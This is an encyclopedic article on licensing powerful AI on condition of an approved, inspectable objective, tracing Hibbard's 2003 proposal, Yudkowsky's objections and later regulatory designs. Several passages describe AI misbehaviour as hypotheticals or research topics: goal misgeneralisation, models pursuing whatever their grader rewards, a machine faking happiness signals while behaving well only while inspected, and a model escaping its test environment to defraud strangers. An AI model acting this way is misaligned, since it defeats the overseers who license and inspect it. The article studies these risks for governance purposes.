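# Licensing advanced AI systems on condition of an explicit, inspectable objective

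## What the proposal asks for and the terms it uses

Licensing on condition of an explicit objective is a proposed way of regulating powerful artificial intelligence. It would be illegal to build or run an AI system above a certain level of power without a licence, meaning prior permission from a public authority. The authority could refuse the licence, attach conditions to it or withdraw it later, so the rule would be stricter than a duty to register or be audited. The authority would license only developers who had written down the system's aim, had it approved, and opened the system to inspectors who could check it. Bill Hibbard (2003) sketched such a rule in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, an email from the University of Wisconsin, with human happiness as the only permitted starting aim.

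Much of the proposal is ordinary regulation. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, which the Berkeley computer scientist gave to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023, lists nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches as things that governments already regulate on the principle that the provider must show the product meets stated safety criteria before selling it. The proposal is unusual because its criterion concerns the product's objective. A medicines agency asks what a pill does to patients, and a pill has no objective to inspect. The question at least makes sense for AI systems, because many of them contain a rule that specifies an aim.

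### Objective functions and their relatives

An objective function is a mathematical rule that scores outcomes or outputs. Developers build or train a system to maximise or minimise the score.

A program plans a delivery van's route from a depot to customers A, B and C and back. It has a list of driving times: from the depot, 10 minutes to A, 15 to B and 20 to C; between customers, 12 minutes from A to B, 25 from A to C and 8 from B to C. The program adds up the minutes for every possible order of visits. The order A, B, C takes 50 minutes, A, C, B takes 58, and B, A, C takes 72. The other three orders are these routes in reverse and take the same time. The program prints the 50-minute route.

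The objective function here is the line of code that adds up the minutes. The list of driving times and the procedure that tries each order are separate from it. A firm with two hundred customers would need a much more efficient procedure, since no computer can try every order of two hundred stops, but it could keep the same objective. Anything the sum leaves out has no effect on the result. If the van passes a school between A and B just as the children come out, the program still prints the 50-minute round.

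For most of its history, the field of AI built machines that work out how to achieve an objective people give them, such as checkmate or reaching a destination typed into a navigation app. Russell calls this the "standard model" of AI. A licensing rule about objectives fits such machines very well.

Four neighbouring terms are easy to confuse with "objective", and with each other.

A **loss function** is the score that training reduces. Suppose the delivery firm estimates its driving times with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The loss could be the gap between the estimated and actual minutes on past trips. Training would then adjust the parameters a little at a time to shrink that gap.

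A **reward function** is the score that reinforcement learning trains a system to increase. The system tries things and receives a number for how well they went. A program can compute this number (for example, minus one point for each minute on the road), or a person can give it. It can also come from a reward model, a second neural network trained on human or AI judgements.

A **utility function** is a theoretical description of an agent's preferences that ranks outcomes by number. A human dispatcher might accept five extra minutes to keep the van away from the school but refuse fifteen. An economist can write those preferences as a utility function even if the dispatcher has never done so.

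A **learned goal** is what a trained system tends to bring about, which may differ from what its developers trained it on. In the standard example, a video game agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level during training. When the coin is moved, the agent may skilfully pass every obstacle but run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that optimising a model for an objective does not guarantee that the model will learn to pursue that objective rather than a stand-in for it.

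The coin game matters for licensing because its reward was correct: the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points this out in distinguishing two kinds of failure. In goal misspecification, the designers write an objective that fails to capture what they meant, as with the van and the school. In goal misgeneralisation, the system acquires a different goal even if the objective is perfect. *CoinRun* (2023) formalises this with two reward functions, an intended one and a "behavioral" one. The agent acts everywhere as a maximiser of the behavioural one, and on the training levels a maximiser of the intended one would act the same way. An examiner who read the reward function and watched the agent only on its training levels would therefore find nothing wrong.

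The routing program cannot fail in this second way, because it only computes the totals and picks the lowest. A trained system might, and it may not even have one steady goal to discover. A 2026 study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* examines whether AI systems fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by taking actions that further no goal.

### How developers make a language model

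A licensing law would now mostly concern large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers make them in stages, and the score changes from stage to stage.

The first stage is prediction, or pretraining. The developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the parameters to make the actual next word somewhat more probable. Russell says the ChatGPT model of that period had 175 billion parameters and was trained on several hundred billion words. The resulting model is very good at continuing text but has no particular tendency to answer questions.

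Developers next train the model on examples of the desired conduct. For ChatGPT, paid participants worked in pairs, one asking questions and the other playing a polite and helpful machine. The model then learned to predict this kind of text.

People then rank several of the model's answers for accuracy, politeness, appropriateness and similar qualities. Developers use these rankings to train a reward model, then use reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. They have since added a great deal of training on tasks where a program can verify the result without human judgement, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass a set of tests. Progress in capability increasingly comes from post-training, the work done after pretraining, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026 as summarised in heise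 online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Many developers also write a behaviour specification, which describes in ordinary language how the model is meant to behave. They can use such a text in training. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI", as Russell describes it, the model ranks and criticises its own possible answers against a set of principles in English, so people need to rank fewer answers.

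A developer ordered to hand over the objective could offer the prediction loss, the reward model or the behaviour specification, but none of these is the counterpart of the sum of minutes. The prediction loss is short and clear, but it has almost no bearing on how the finished model will respond to a request for help with a poison. The reward model bears on that directly, but it is another large neural network. The behaviour specification is readable, but it is prose, and no formula connects it to what the model does.

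The learned goal lies behind all of them, and the developer may know little about it. In 2023, Russell worried that a model trained to imitate human writing might pick up the purposes people write for, such as persuading, selling or courting, and that nobody had a way to find out which. OpenAI's alignment blog describes another possibility, that a model may learn to pursue whatever its grader rewards instead of what its designers intended. Researchers at Anthropic have trained a model to do this in order to study the behavior.

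### Explicit, inspectable, legible, approved

The proposal asks for an objective with four properties. An objective is *explicit* if someone has written it down, *inspectable* if an outside examiner can access it, *legible* if the examiner can understand it, and *approved* if the authority has judged it acceptable. An objective can have one of these properties and lack another, as the example of the delivery firm can illustrate.

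In the program as described, the objective is one line long. If the firm opens the code to the inspector, that objective is explicit, inspectable and legible. The authority may still refuse it because of the school. It might require an extra term that adds a ten-minute penalty to any round using the road between A and B. The round the program previously chose then scores 60, while the round A, C, B still scores 58 because it avoids that road, so the program prints A, C, B. Supporters of the proposal hope it will work this way, with an official reading the objective, seeing what it leaves out and having it changed before the van sets off.

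If the firm declares its code a trade secret, the objective is still as explicit and simple as before, but nobody outside the firm can see it. The authority can then approve only the firm's description of the objective.

The firm could instead train a neural network on ten years of customers' complaints and drivers' ratings, use it in place of the sum to score whole rounds, and give the inspector all two million parameters. The scoring rule would be explicit in the sense that one identifiable file produces the score, and the inspector could enter any round and see its score. But a person could not tell from the parameters why one round gets 0.81 and another 0.34, so the objective would be inspectable but not legible. The same is true of a reward model used to train a chatbot, which is much larger.

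In the last version, the firm trains a network to copy the choices of its most experienced dispatcher, without scoring rounds at all. The loss function is explicit, but it only measures how closely the network matches her choices, so the inspector learns nothing about roads from it. She may have followed a pattern, such as avoiding the school or favouring a customer who tipped, and the network may have learned it. Nobody wrote the pattern down, so the inspector would find no statement of it even with full access to the firm. A language model fresh from pretraining resembles this version more than any of the others.

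Russell made the same distinction between access and understanding. He told the senators that deep learning systems are black boxes because their insides "are largely impossible to understand", even though anyone with access can examine them. Research on interpreting these systems has advanced since 2023 but has not settled the matter. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, still lists how well developers can look inside a model among the factors that determine whether they lose control of it.

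Legibility also depends on who is reading and how long they have. An inspector with one afternoon could not make sense of a routing objective with nine hundred weighted terms, even if each term were plain. Approval does not strictly require legibility, since an authority could run the opaque scoring network on a thousand sample rounds and approve it because the results looked fine. The authority would then be approving the network's behavior under test rather than its aim, and much of the argument over the proposal is about whether approving the behavior can substitute for approving the aim.

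### Why the idea attracts people

The first attraction of licensing is that it applies before harm occurs. The law usually deals with dangerous products through liability, which makes whoever causes the damage pay for it. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece published by Common Dreams in autumn 2026, argues that insurance, bonds, capital requirements and compensation funds all assume that money can repair the harm afterwards, and that it cannot repair a catastrophe. It concludes that only preventive regulation is adequate, with licences, independent tests before deployment and a legal power to halt.

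Liability also prevents some accidents, because a firm that expects to pay for them takes care to avoid them. But the deterrent stops growing once the damage exceeds what the firm owns. Shareholders can lose no more than they put in, so a disaster that would bankrupt the company ten times over deters them no more than one that would bankrupt it once. For harms of that size, the case for requiring prior permission looks sound. That is not a reason to abolish liability, and Amodei would keep both. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on his essay, he wants officials to have the power to block training or release, and companies to remain liable for carelessness even when they have obeyed the AI rules.

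These arguments support licensing in general. To justify making the licence depend on an objective, supporters also need the premise that nobody can list in advance everything a capable system might do. A rule against particular acts covers only the acts its drafters imagined, while a rule about the system's aim would also cover the others, if the system really has that aim. In another message from May 2003, Hibbard wrote that the place to ensure safety is in an AI's values, and that its learning and reasoning need only be accurate.

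Social media offers some support for this idea. Platforms train their recommender systems to maximise clicks or engagement. According to Russell, theoretical analysis and simulations suggest that such systems do this partly by changing their users, nudging them towards tastes that are easier to predict. The evidence is limited to these because, he says, the companies' secrecy has kept researchers from running large experiments. Still, the objective was explicit and short, and an official who read "maximise clicks" before launch could have asked what else, besides good recommendations, makes people click.

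Licensing has attracted more support than the requirement for an explicit objective. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would require companies to get federal authorisation to develop qualifying advanced models and approval before deploying them. The bill was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes model reviews and monitoring for dangerous capabilities but contains no requirement for a written objective. Amodei's five principles, as Mynavi News lists them, do not contain one either. Russell wanted providers licensed and wanted systems taken off the market if they copied themselves or broke into other computers. He told the senators that no one yet knew how to write a safety criterion that would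 prohibit only the systems that pose an existential risk.

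## Hibbard's 2003 regulation of machine motives

Hibbard drafted his regulation during an argument on SL4, a mailing list where people debated the prospect of superhuman AI. The argument began on 9 May 2003 with his attack on the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a research organisation that wanted AI designed to be "friendly" to humans and expected any rules from Congress to be unworkable. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued that the corporations and governments that owned the most powerful machines, rather than researchers, would choose the machines' values, and that they would choose profit or political and military power. He expected the dangerous machines to run on five-billion-dollar computers, not five-thousand-dollar ones, and he wanted a government agency to monitor their development.

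On 26 May Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the institute, issued a challenge that he wrote no advocate of regulation had yet met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". The regulation also had to improve the chances of a safe "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence starts to grow very fast. Hibbard (2003) answered three days later in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, admitting that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation, security or law enforcement.

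### The rule

The one-paragraph draft covers any artifact that learns, meaning that its responses to inputs change over time, and that can perform at least N mathematical operations a second. Such a machine must have human happiness as its only initial "reinforcement value", Hibbard's term for a reward function. A program would compute the reward, and experts in human behaviour would train it by supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language.

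Hibbard guessed, based on the opinions of various experts, that N should be 10^15. He wanted a figure low enough to cover any machine significantly more intelligent than a person and high enough to exclude ordinary computing. The regulation would not cover most weather models at any speed, because they do not learn. A "mundane" learning system that needed more speed could get an exemption if inspectors verified how its owner used it, and courts would settle disputes.

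The law would therefore contain only part of the objective, the words "human happiness", while the machine would maximise the output of a trained classifier. As with the delivery firm's network trained on complaints and ratings, inspectors could examine the classifier but not understand it. In practice, the authority could approve only the choice of experts, the material they showed the classifier and the rate at which its outputs matched their judgements. Hibbard still preferred this to guidelines written in words such as "good" and "valid", because a wealthy organisation could define those words to suit itself.

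The words "only" and "initial" in Hibbard's 2003 rule also cause problems. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) wrote that an intelligent machine also needs a value for predictive accuracy, to learn how the world works. Read literally, the word "only" forbids that value. If an authority counted a prediction loss as a reinforcement value, the rule would also forbid pretraining any large language model. And because the rule applies to the "initial" value, it doesn't limit what that value may later become.

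### Two ways to enforce it

Hibbard called enforcement a hard problem and described a strict and a less strict approach. Under the strict one, only a government project, which he compared to the Manhattan Project, could build learning machines above the threshold, much as only the government may build nuclear weapons. The project could include private contractors and several competing designs, and its huge resources would draw talented designers away from outlaw projects.

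The less strict approach keeps the government project and adds licences for private ones. Inspectors would work inside each licensed design team, an early version of the embedded evaluators that Amodei called for in 2026. The designers would have to convince the inspectors that their design complied with the rule. Under either approach, the National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee a review of every design.

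To find unlicensed projects, Hibbard proposed monitoring hardware and people. Chips are widespread, but few factories make them, so a government could have a control built into every chip above a certain power. The control would detect when the chip was being used in a large cluster on a tightly coupled problem, one whose parts must keep exchanging results, and would shut the chip down unless it had an inspection certificate. Hibbard modelled this on TCPA, a plan to build copyright protection into chips, though he opposed that plan. Governments could also ban open sales of powerful chips and supply them only to certified, inspected server centres.

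The police would cultivate informers. An ambitious AI project needs many people, and Hibbard noted that people in outlaw groups take bribes, feud and turn each other in. Treaties would ban the military use of learning machines above the threshold, and bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency would coordinate inspection.

Hibbard meant this regulation to be temporary. Enforcement had to hold only until the singularity, when it would become the responsibility of the machines that had come through it, which he hoped would be safe.

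### How much computing is 10^15 operations a second?

Hibbard's threshold of 10^15 operations a second was high in 2003. He expected machine intelligence to appear first in a facility like Japan's Earth Simulator, a supercomputer that performed 4 × 10^13 operations a second, one twenty-fifth of the threshold. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) report in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that by November 2012 the fastest supercomputer reached 10^16 operations a second, ten times the threshold, while the five-hundredth fastest reached 10^13.

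A single chip can now reach Hibbard's threshold. Nvidia rates its H100, a data-centre processor released in 2022, at about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, and newer chips are faster. The H100 performs about 7 × 10^13 operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 2 × 10^15 in 8-bit arithmetic. Whether one chip falls under the rule therefore depends on what counts as an operation, which Hibbard left undefined.

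The limit on open sales has aged worse. Hibbard set it at N/M, with M at 1,000 or 10,000. Taking M as 1,000 gives 10^12 operations a second per chip, which he thought was plenty for pictures and sound and close to the most that the chip technology of the day could reach. Apple rated the AI processor in its 2023 iPhone 15 Pro at 35 trillion operations a second, or 3.5 × 10^13. That is 35 times the limit, so the rule as written would bar the phone from open sale. Together, 29 such phones exceed 10^15 operations a second.

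Legislators could raise the threshold, but it is hard to know how high. It is meant to mark the point where a machine might be significantly more intelligent than a person. Sotala and Yampolskiy report two estimates of the brain's capacity, 10^14 operations a second from Hans Moravec and 10^17 from Nick Bostrom. Hibbard's threshold is ten times Moravec's estimate but a hundredth of Bostrom's. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that there is no reliable way to convert between the operations in brain estimates and those in supercomputer ratings.

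A limit on speed also does not limit the total amount of computation. A machine running at 10^14 operations a second does in ten days what a machine running at 10^15 does in one. If the slower machine had enough memory, a developer willing to wait could use it to train the same model while staying below the threshold.

Hibbard wrote that no plan could meet every contingency, and he knew that progress in AI might make his limit on chip speed too high. One of his "wild cards" was the possibility that Novamente, an AI project of the time, would show human-level intelligence at 10^11 operations per second, a tenth of the speed he would have let anyone buy in a single chip.

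### Nine objections

On the day of Yudkowsky's challenge, Hibbard sent the list a long message answering nine objections to regulation, several of them briefly. Rules might slow law-abiding projects and let outlaws win, but he argued that outlaws would be slow too, because they would have to hide their computers and designers. A hidden project might use AI to make a world-destroying nanotechnology weapon, but he judged that extra risk smaller than the risk of leaving AI unregulated. He called countries without rules "a disturbing problem" and hoped the spread of democracy would shrink it.

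Hibbard also argued that regulation would not limit machine intelligence to what officials could understand, because safe AIs could design and check their successors. Nor, in his view, would the goal of human happiness limit it, because human aspirations are insatiable. Some critics preferred universal altruism. He replied that no behaviour gives everyone what they want, and that a machine with values broader than human welfare might act against humans.

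One of three objections that bear directly on whether an authority can license an objective was that government employees could not understand the designs. Hibbard defended the employees, who had included the scientists of the Manhattan Project. His better argument was that designers would have to satisfy the regulators, as with any dangerous technology, and that if some smart designers refused, others just as smart would cooperate.

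That is a good answer when the designer understands the design and the official does not. But neither may understand a large neural network, and then the designer cannot meet the burden of proof. Inspectors would either refuse every licence or settle for approving systems based on their behaviour in tests.

Another objection was that nobody can know what an AI is thinking. Hibbard agreed that no one can trace or predict an AI's detailed thoughts, but he argued that we can predict in general that it will try to satisfy its reinforcement values. Similarly, a spectator who cannot follow a chess program's calculations still knows that it is trying to win. This idea accounts for much of the appeal of licensing objectives, because inspectors would not have to trace the machine's thoughts, which is the hardest part of their job. But it assumes that a trained machine pursues the reward its builders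 gave it, which the agent in the coin game did not do.

The remaining objection was that some designs do not use reinforcement values. Hibbard replied that reinforcement learning is the essence of intelligence, and that designs that look different are still, at base, learning behaviour that satisfies some values. Hibbard (2015) argued this more carefully in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, using the mathematical result that if an agent can rank any two outcomes, and its rankings never run in a circle, then some utility function expresses them.

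The result is sound but of little help to an inspector, because it guarantees only that a function describing the agent exists, not that the machine contains one. A trained system may also fail the condition if its choices change with the wording of a question.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the draft regulation the day it appeared. In the passages Hibbard quoted the next morning, Yudkowsky objected that a machine rewarded for happy faces and voices could produce them with "euphoride", an imaginary pleasure drug, or by making quintillions of tiny mannequins. The reward would appear to work for as long as the machine lacked the power to replace people, or calculated that it would lose the fight. This is a particular problem for licensing, because inspectors would examine the machine while it was still behaving well. Yudkowsky added that if he were inclined to pass regulations,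 he would prohibit Hibbard's architecture.

Yudkowsky (2003) trusted the legislators no more than the classifier. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, he wrote that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew, and that democracy gives only an illusion of infallibility.

Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was describing a stimulus-response loop, not an intelligent mind. An intelligent machine, he argued, would build a model of the world and use it to predict the long-term effects of its behaviour. It would learn that happiness goes with family, food, freedom and meaningful work, and that drug addiction goes with misery. He gave the example of babies, who start with simple values about warmth, milk and smiles and come to love their mothers. He also said that he lived for the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll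 and a tape recording.

The comparison assumes a good deal, because a baby starts with a human brain, while the regulation specifies only a classifier and a minimum speed. A machine could meet both requirements without developing as a child does. Hibbard argued more convincingly that Yudkowsky's objection applies to any objective defined by things a machine can observe, and that the alternative, a goal stated in undefined words, leaves each builder free to interpret it. They never settled the matter, and Yudkowsky later returned to it in *Magical Categories*, using the example of a galaxy full of molecular smiley-faces.

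Hibbard eventually turned the original challenge back on Yudkowsky. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked how anyone would enforce Yudkowsky's own friendly design except through government, unless the institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react. The question was fair, because a safe design doesn't protect people from machines built without it.

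### What Hibbard changed later

Hibbard's 2005 essay still called for regulating the motives of intelligent machines, backed by treaties and by public research money to help regulated projects outcompete illegal ones. But it changed the objective so that expressions of happiness would stand for long-term life satisfaction, and machines would have to weight the distant future heavily enough not to pander to immediate pleasure.

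The weighting works through a discount rate, which sets how much less a reward counts the later it comes. Suppose a drug gives a person 10 units of happiness today but takes away 1 unit on each of the next 30 days. If the machine halves the value of a reward for each day of delay, the 30 bad days together count for about 1 unit, and the machine supplies the drug. If it reduces the value by only 1 per cent a day, they count for nearly 26 units, and the machine does not supply it. The happiness classifier is the same in both cases, so an authority that approved the classifier but overlooked the discount rate would not know whether it had licensed a machine that would supply the drug.

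Hibbard also wanted machines to put the least happy people first. He then realised that a machine might cause the deaths of inconsolably unhappy people, so he proposed that it keep counting them after death, at the maximum level of unhappiness. To people who feared that a machine would mistake smiling dolls for happy humans, he answered that a super-intelligent machine would recognise humans and their happiness more accurately than humans do. His enforcement plan, meanwhile, became shorter. Sotala and Yampolskiy remark in their survey that the 2005 essay's call for international regulation does not go into much detail.

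In *Open Source AI* (2008), Hibbard argued that the designers of superhuman AI act on behalf of all humanity, whether they like it or not, and that the public should therefore be able to examine their designs. He doubted that anyone could prove a design would stay friendly as it evolved, because proving something about the machine's intentions would require proving what it could achieve in the physical world. As the next best thing, he proposed that as many intelligent people as possible search the design for flaws.

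If a licensing authority published an approved design, thousands of people could inspect it for free, but enforcement would be harder because people who would never apply for a licence would also have the design. Hibbard acknowledged this danger and trusted competent, well-meaning developers to build AI first and use it to stop the others. He also dropped his comparison with nuclear weapons, arguing that elites have reasons not to use the weapons they keep secret, whereas an elite with its own AI would gain power by using it.

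His 2015 book replaced the happiness classifier with a utility function that combines the values of every person. He had decided that people cannot adequately describe their values in any set of rules, and that machines should learn them statistically. In simplified form, the function for a society D is

U = Σ f(u_d) / |D|,

where u_d is the value that person d gives an outcome, |D| is the number of people, and f is a function that makes gains to the least satisfied count for more. A private owner could substitute

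U = Σ c(d) u_d,

where the weights c(d) add up to 1 and might follow share ownership.

Suppose three people rate two outcomes from 0 to 1, giving the first 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the second 0.6 each. With the square root as f, the public formula gives 0.74 for the first outcome and 0.77 for the second, so the machine chooses the second. If all the weight goes to the first person, the machine chooses the first outcome, because that person rates it 0.9 and the other 0.6. An inspector could read this difference in weighting directly from the formula, but not the values u_d, which the machine would have to learn by observing everyone. Hibbard conceded that the design was extremely intrusive.

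The book offers little on enforcement. Hibbard wrote that safety constraints on many competing systems may be difficult to enforce, and he asked for public access to the design and management of AI. He still favoured regulation, and in an interview from the same period with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly SIAI), he said it would be absurd to require licences for automatic weapons and explosives but leave the development of above-human-level AI unregulated. By then he worried about the drafting. MIRI's *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence* records his comparison of two US banking laws, one of 37 pages from 1933 and one of 848 pages from 2010. He expected armies of lawyers, with help from the AI systems themselves, to make any AI law similarly long.

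### Carlson's licences without a state

Hibbard always assumed that governments would enforce the rules, but Kristen Carlson, a researcher at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and Harvard Medical School, distrusts them in that role. In *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019), Carlson argues that state licensing invites corruption and capture by special interests, and that a central authority is easier to hack or infiltrate than a dispersed one. Carlson instead proposes "market licences", under which developers would license critical AI components to one another by contract, and AI systems would eventually do the same among themselves.

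Carlson's scheme relies on a distributed ledger, or blockchain, which is a record kept in many copies that members add to by consensus and no single member can secretly change. Carlson would store each system's ethics on the ledger, where anyone could read them but nobody could alter them. In this scheme, morality means using neither force nor fraud. The ledger would also record the use of every component, and members would punish violations by cutting the offender off from society's resources. Automatic contracts would handle much of the enforcement, since Carlson expects AI to evolve too fast for humans to follow.

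Unlike the licence in Hibbard's scheme, a market licence is a private agreement, like a patent licence, and someone who can do without the licensed component needs no permission. Carlson accepts some of the consequences, namely that his scheme has no solution in certain cases where a malicious person already has the means to do harm, and that its rules do not by themselves deal with a single AI that gains overwhelming power.

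The ledger would prove that a developer has not changed the text since its approval, but it would not show that the machine acts on the text. For that, Carlson relies on a control structure that derives every action from the values at its roots, and describes a fully deductive version as an ideal. An inspector could trace an action in such a structure back to a stored value, but large neural networks do not work that way.

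### The argument in four premises

Hibbard never set out his case as a formal argument, but it needs four premises:

1. A learning system's objective is the main thing that determines its conduct.
2. People can write an objective that is safe for a powerful system to pursue.
3. An inspector can establish that a given system has that objective.
4. Authorities can prevent people from building or running unlicensed systems.

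If all four premises are true, licensing on condition of an approved objective would keep dangerous learning systems out of use. If conduct depends mainly on something other than the objective, inspecting the objective reveals little about what the machine will do. If nobody can write a safe objective, the authority will approve a harmful one in good faith, as Yudkowsky thought it would with human happiness. If inspectors cannot establish what a system's objective is, a licence certifies only what the developer wrote in the application. And if unlicensed systems are easy to build, the rule will restrain only developers who choose to comply.

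Hibbard's evidence for the premises is uneven. He supported the first with a theory of intelligence, the second with a classifier that nobody had built at the scale he imagined, and the third with capable inspectors and a burden of proof. The fourth has the most practical support, because large computing projects are hard to hide and there are few chip factories, though his numbers are out of date.

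Hibbard did not claim that regulation was sure to succeed. He argued that prohibiting AI was impossible and that leaving it unregulated was worse than regulating it, since he put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation "close to 1.0". At that risk, even a rule with a one-in-five chance of working would be worth a great deal. But the figure was his own judgement, and he gave no calculation to support it. Someone who put the risk at 5 per cent would want much better evidence for all four premises before giving a government control over who may own a fast chip.

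## What a licence does and where it can attach

Hibbard's regulation depends on an authority that can stop a machine before anyone runs it. Licensing gives the authority that ability because it can refuse a licence, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, give the example of a vaccine. To sell one in the United States, a company must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its studies, information about the manufacturer and a draft label, then wait while officials review them and sometimes inspect the factory. The FDA can reject the vaccine, approve it only for certain patients, or revoke the approval later. Selling a vaccine without approval is illegal even if it is safe.

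Registration only makes something known to the state. A car's owner must register it, but the motor vehicle department does not judge whether the car should exist. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides only after weighing the costs and benefits of their use, so a pesticide registration is really a licence, despite its name. An audit produces a finding. Accountants auditing a listed company can publish a damning opinion, but they cannot close the company.

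Certification attests that a product meets a standard. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, gives the example of Tickle Me Elmo in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). The toy had to meet FCC criteria because it gave off a weak radio signal. The FCC did not choose who could make toys, and any toy that met the criteria could carry the certification seal. But where the law forbids selling a product without a certificate, the certificate works much like a licence for that product.

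Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, as when an electricity company's badly maintained line starts a fire. A prohibition allows no one to get permission, so where the law bans human cloning, a laboratory cannot get approval by showing that it would do it carefully.

### From the chip to the customer

An AI licence could attach to the hardware, the training run, the finished model, its deployment, an application built on it, or the developer. This choice determines how early the authority can act and how much of the objective it can inspect at that point.

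The first place a licence can attach is hardware. An authority that licenses data centres learns who has a lot of computing power, and it can require the owners to check their customers. But it learns nothing about an AI system's objective, because the same chips can train a chatbot or forecast the weather.

The training run is the first stage with an objective to inspect. Before it starts, the developer could show an inspector the loss function, the code for any automatic rewards, the instructions for the people who will rank answers, and the behaviour specification. The model does not exist yet, so it cannot have harmed anyone, but it also has no learned goal to examine. The authority would be approving a training plan, and the developer might still change the later steps.

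Once training ends, inspectors can test the model and try to look inside it, but by then it could already do harm. Guha and colleagues report the reasons OpenAI researchers gave for licensing development as well as release: someone could steal or leak a model, a small trial release could make it widely available, and a developer might use a model internally without releasing it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a model that escapes from its test environment and starts defrauding strangers on the internet. A licence required only for release would come too late to prevent this.

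At deployment, the effect of withdrawing a licence depends on how the developer releases the model. If customers send their requests to the developer's computers, the developer can switch the model off on the day it loses its licence. If the developer has published the model's weights (its parameters), anyone may have a copy. The authority can still punish the developer, but it cannot get the copies back.

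Objectives are clearest for specific applications. By October 2022 the FDA had approved more than 500 medical devices that use AI, the first of them in 1995. A program that looks for tumours in scans has one task, and an inspector can count how often it fails. Guha and colleagues compare this kind of testing to crash tests, which work because they imitate common accidents. Researchers call general models "taskless", and no one can list in advance all the uses that a test of them would have to imitate. Yet most proposals for new AI licences are aimed at general models, whose objectives are harder to state.

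Finally, a licence can attach to the developer, as a medical licence covers a surgeon rather than each operation. Ball argues for regulating companies rather than individual models because developers adjust their models almost weekly and any definition of a "frontier model" soon goes out of date. Regulating the company could cover every model it builds, including those it never releases. It could govern how the company chooses, records and changes its models' objectives, but it would not approve any particular objective.

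An inspector cannot examine both the written objective and the learned goal at any single point before harm is possible. The licensing decision could instead be split in two, as it is for nuclear reactors. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) notes that a company needs a permit to construct a reactor and a licence to operate it. An AI authority could likewise approve the written objective before training and examine the finished model before deployment. The first approval would also have to set conditions for the dangerous period in between, such as protection against theft and a test environment cut off from the internet.

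### Two worked designs

The campaign group ControlAI proposes turning national AI safety institutes into licensing regulators. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes three licences. Developers would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations), and would have to submit a risk-reduction plan that includes shutdown procedures. Data centres and cloud providers operating above 10^17 FLOP per second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. Anyone building on a licensed model would need an application licence.

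The first two thresholds work together fairly well, because a developer could not quickly train a model above the training threshold in one unlicensed data centre. The compute licence would cover quite small data centres, since about a hundred H100 chips reach 10^17 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, a data centre would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to perform 10^25 operations. Ten such data centres linked together and running at full speed could do so in under four months. Unlike Hibbard's rule, the compute licence makes no exception for machines that do not learn, so a weather service with enough chips would need a licence.

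ControlAI's regulator would also enforce prohibitions on models below the thresholds. These prohibitions would cover systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, break out of their environment or improve other AI systems, and systems for which nobody has made a robust argument that they will not use dangerous capabilities. The regulator could withdraw an offender's licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges.

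None of the three licences requires a written objective. This matters for the application licence, which would be approved automatically unless the application significantly increased the model's capabilities. Suppose a company retrains a licensed shopping assistant with a reward for how much customers spend. Its objective would change from helping customers to getting them to spend more, but the change would be approved automatically because the assistant would be no more capable. A licence conditional on the objective would prevent this automatic approval, provided the company had to report the new reward.

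The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, sorts AI systems by three properties in its *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). A system is strong in autonomy if it performs many-step tasks or complex actions without much supervision, in generality if it handles many tasks it was not specifically trained for, and in intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best. The requirements become stricter with each additional property in which a system is strong.

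| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approval of a company assessment that puts the risk of major harm below a set level |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Certification of a mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications |
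| 4 | More than 10^27 FLOP in training, or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

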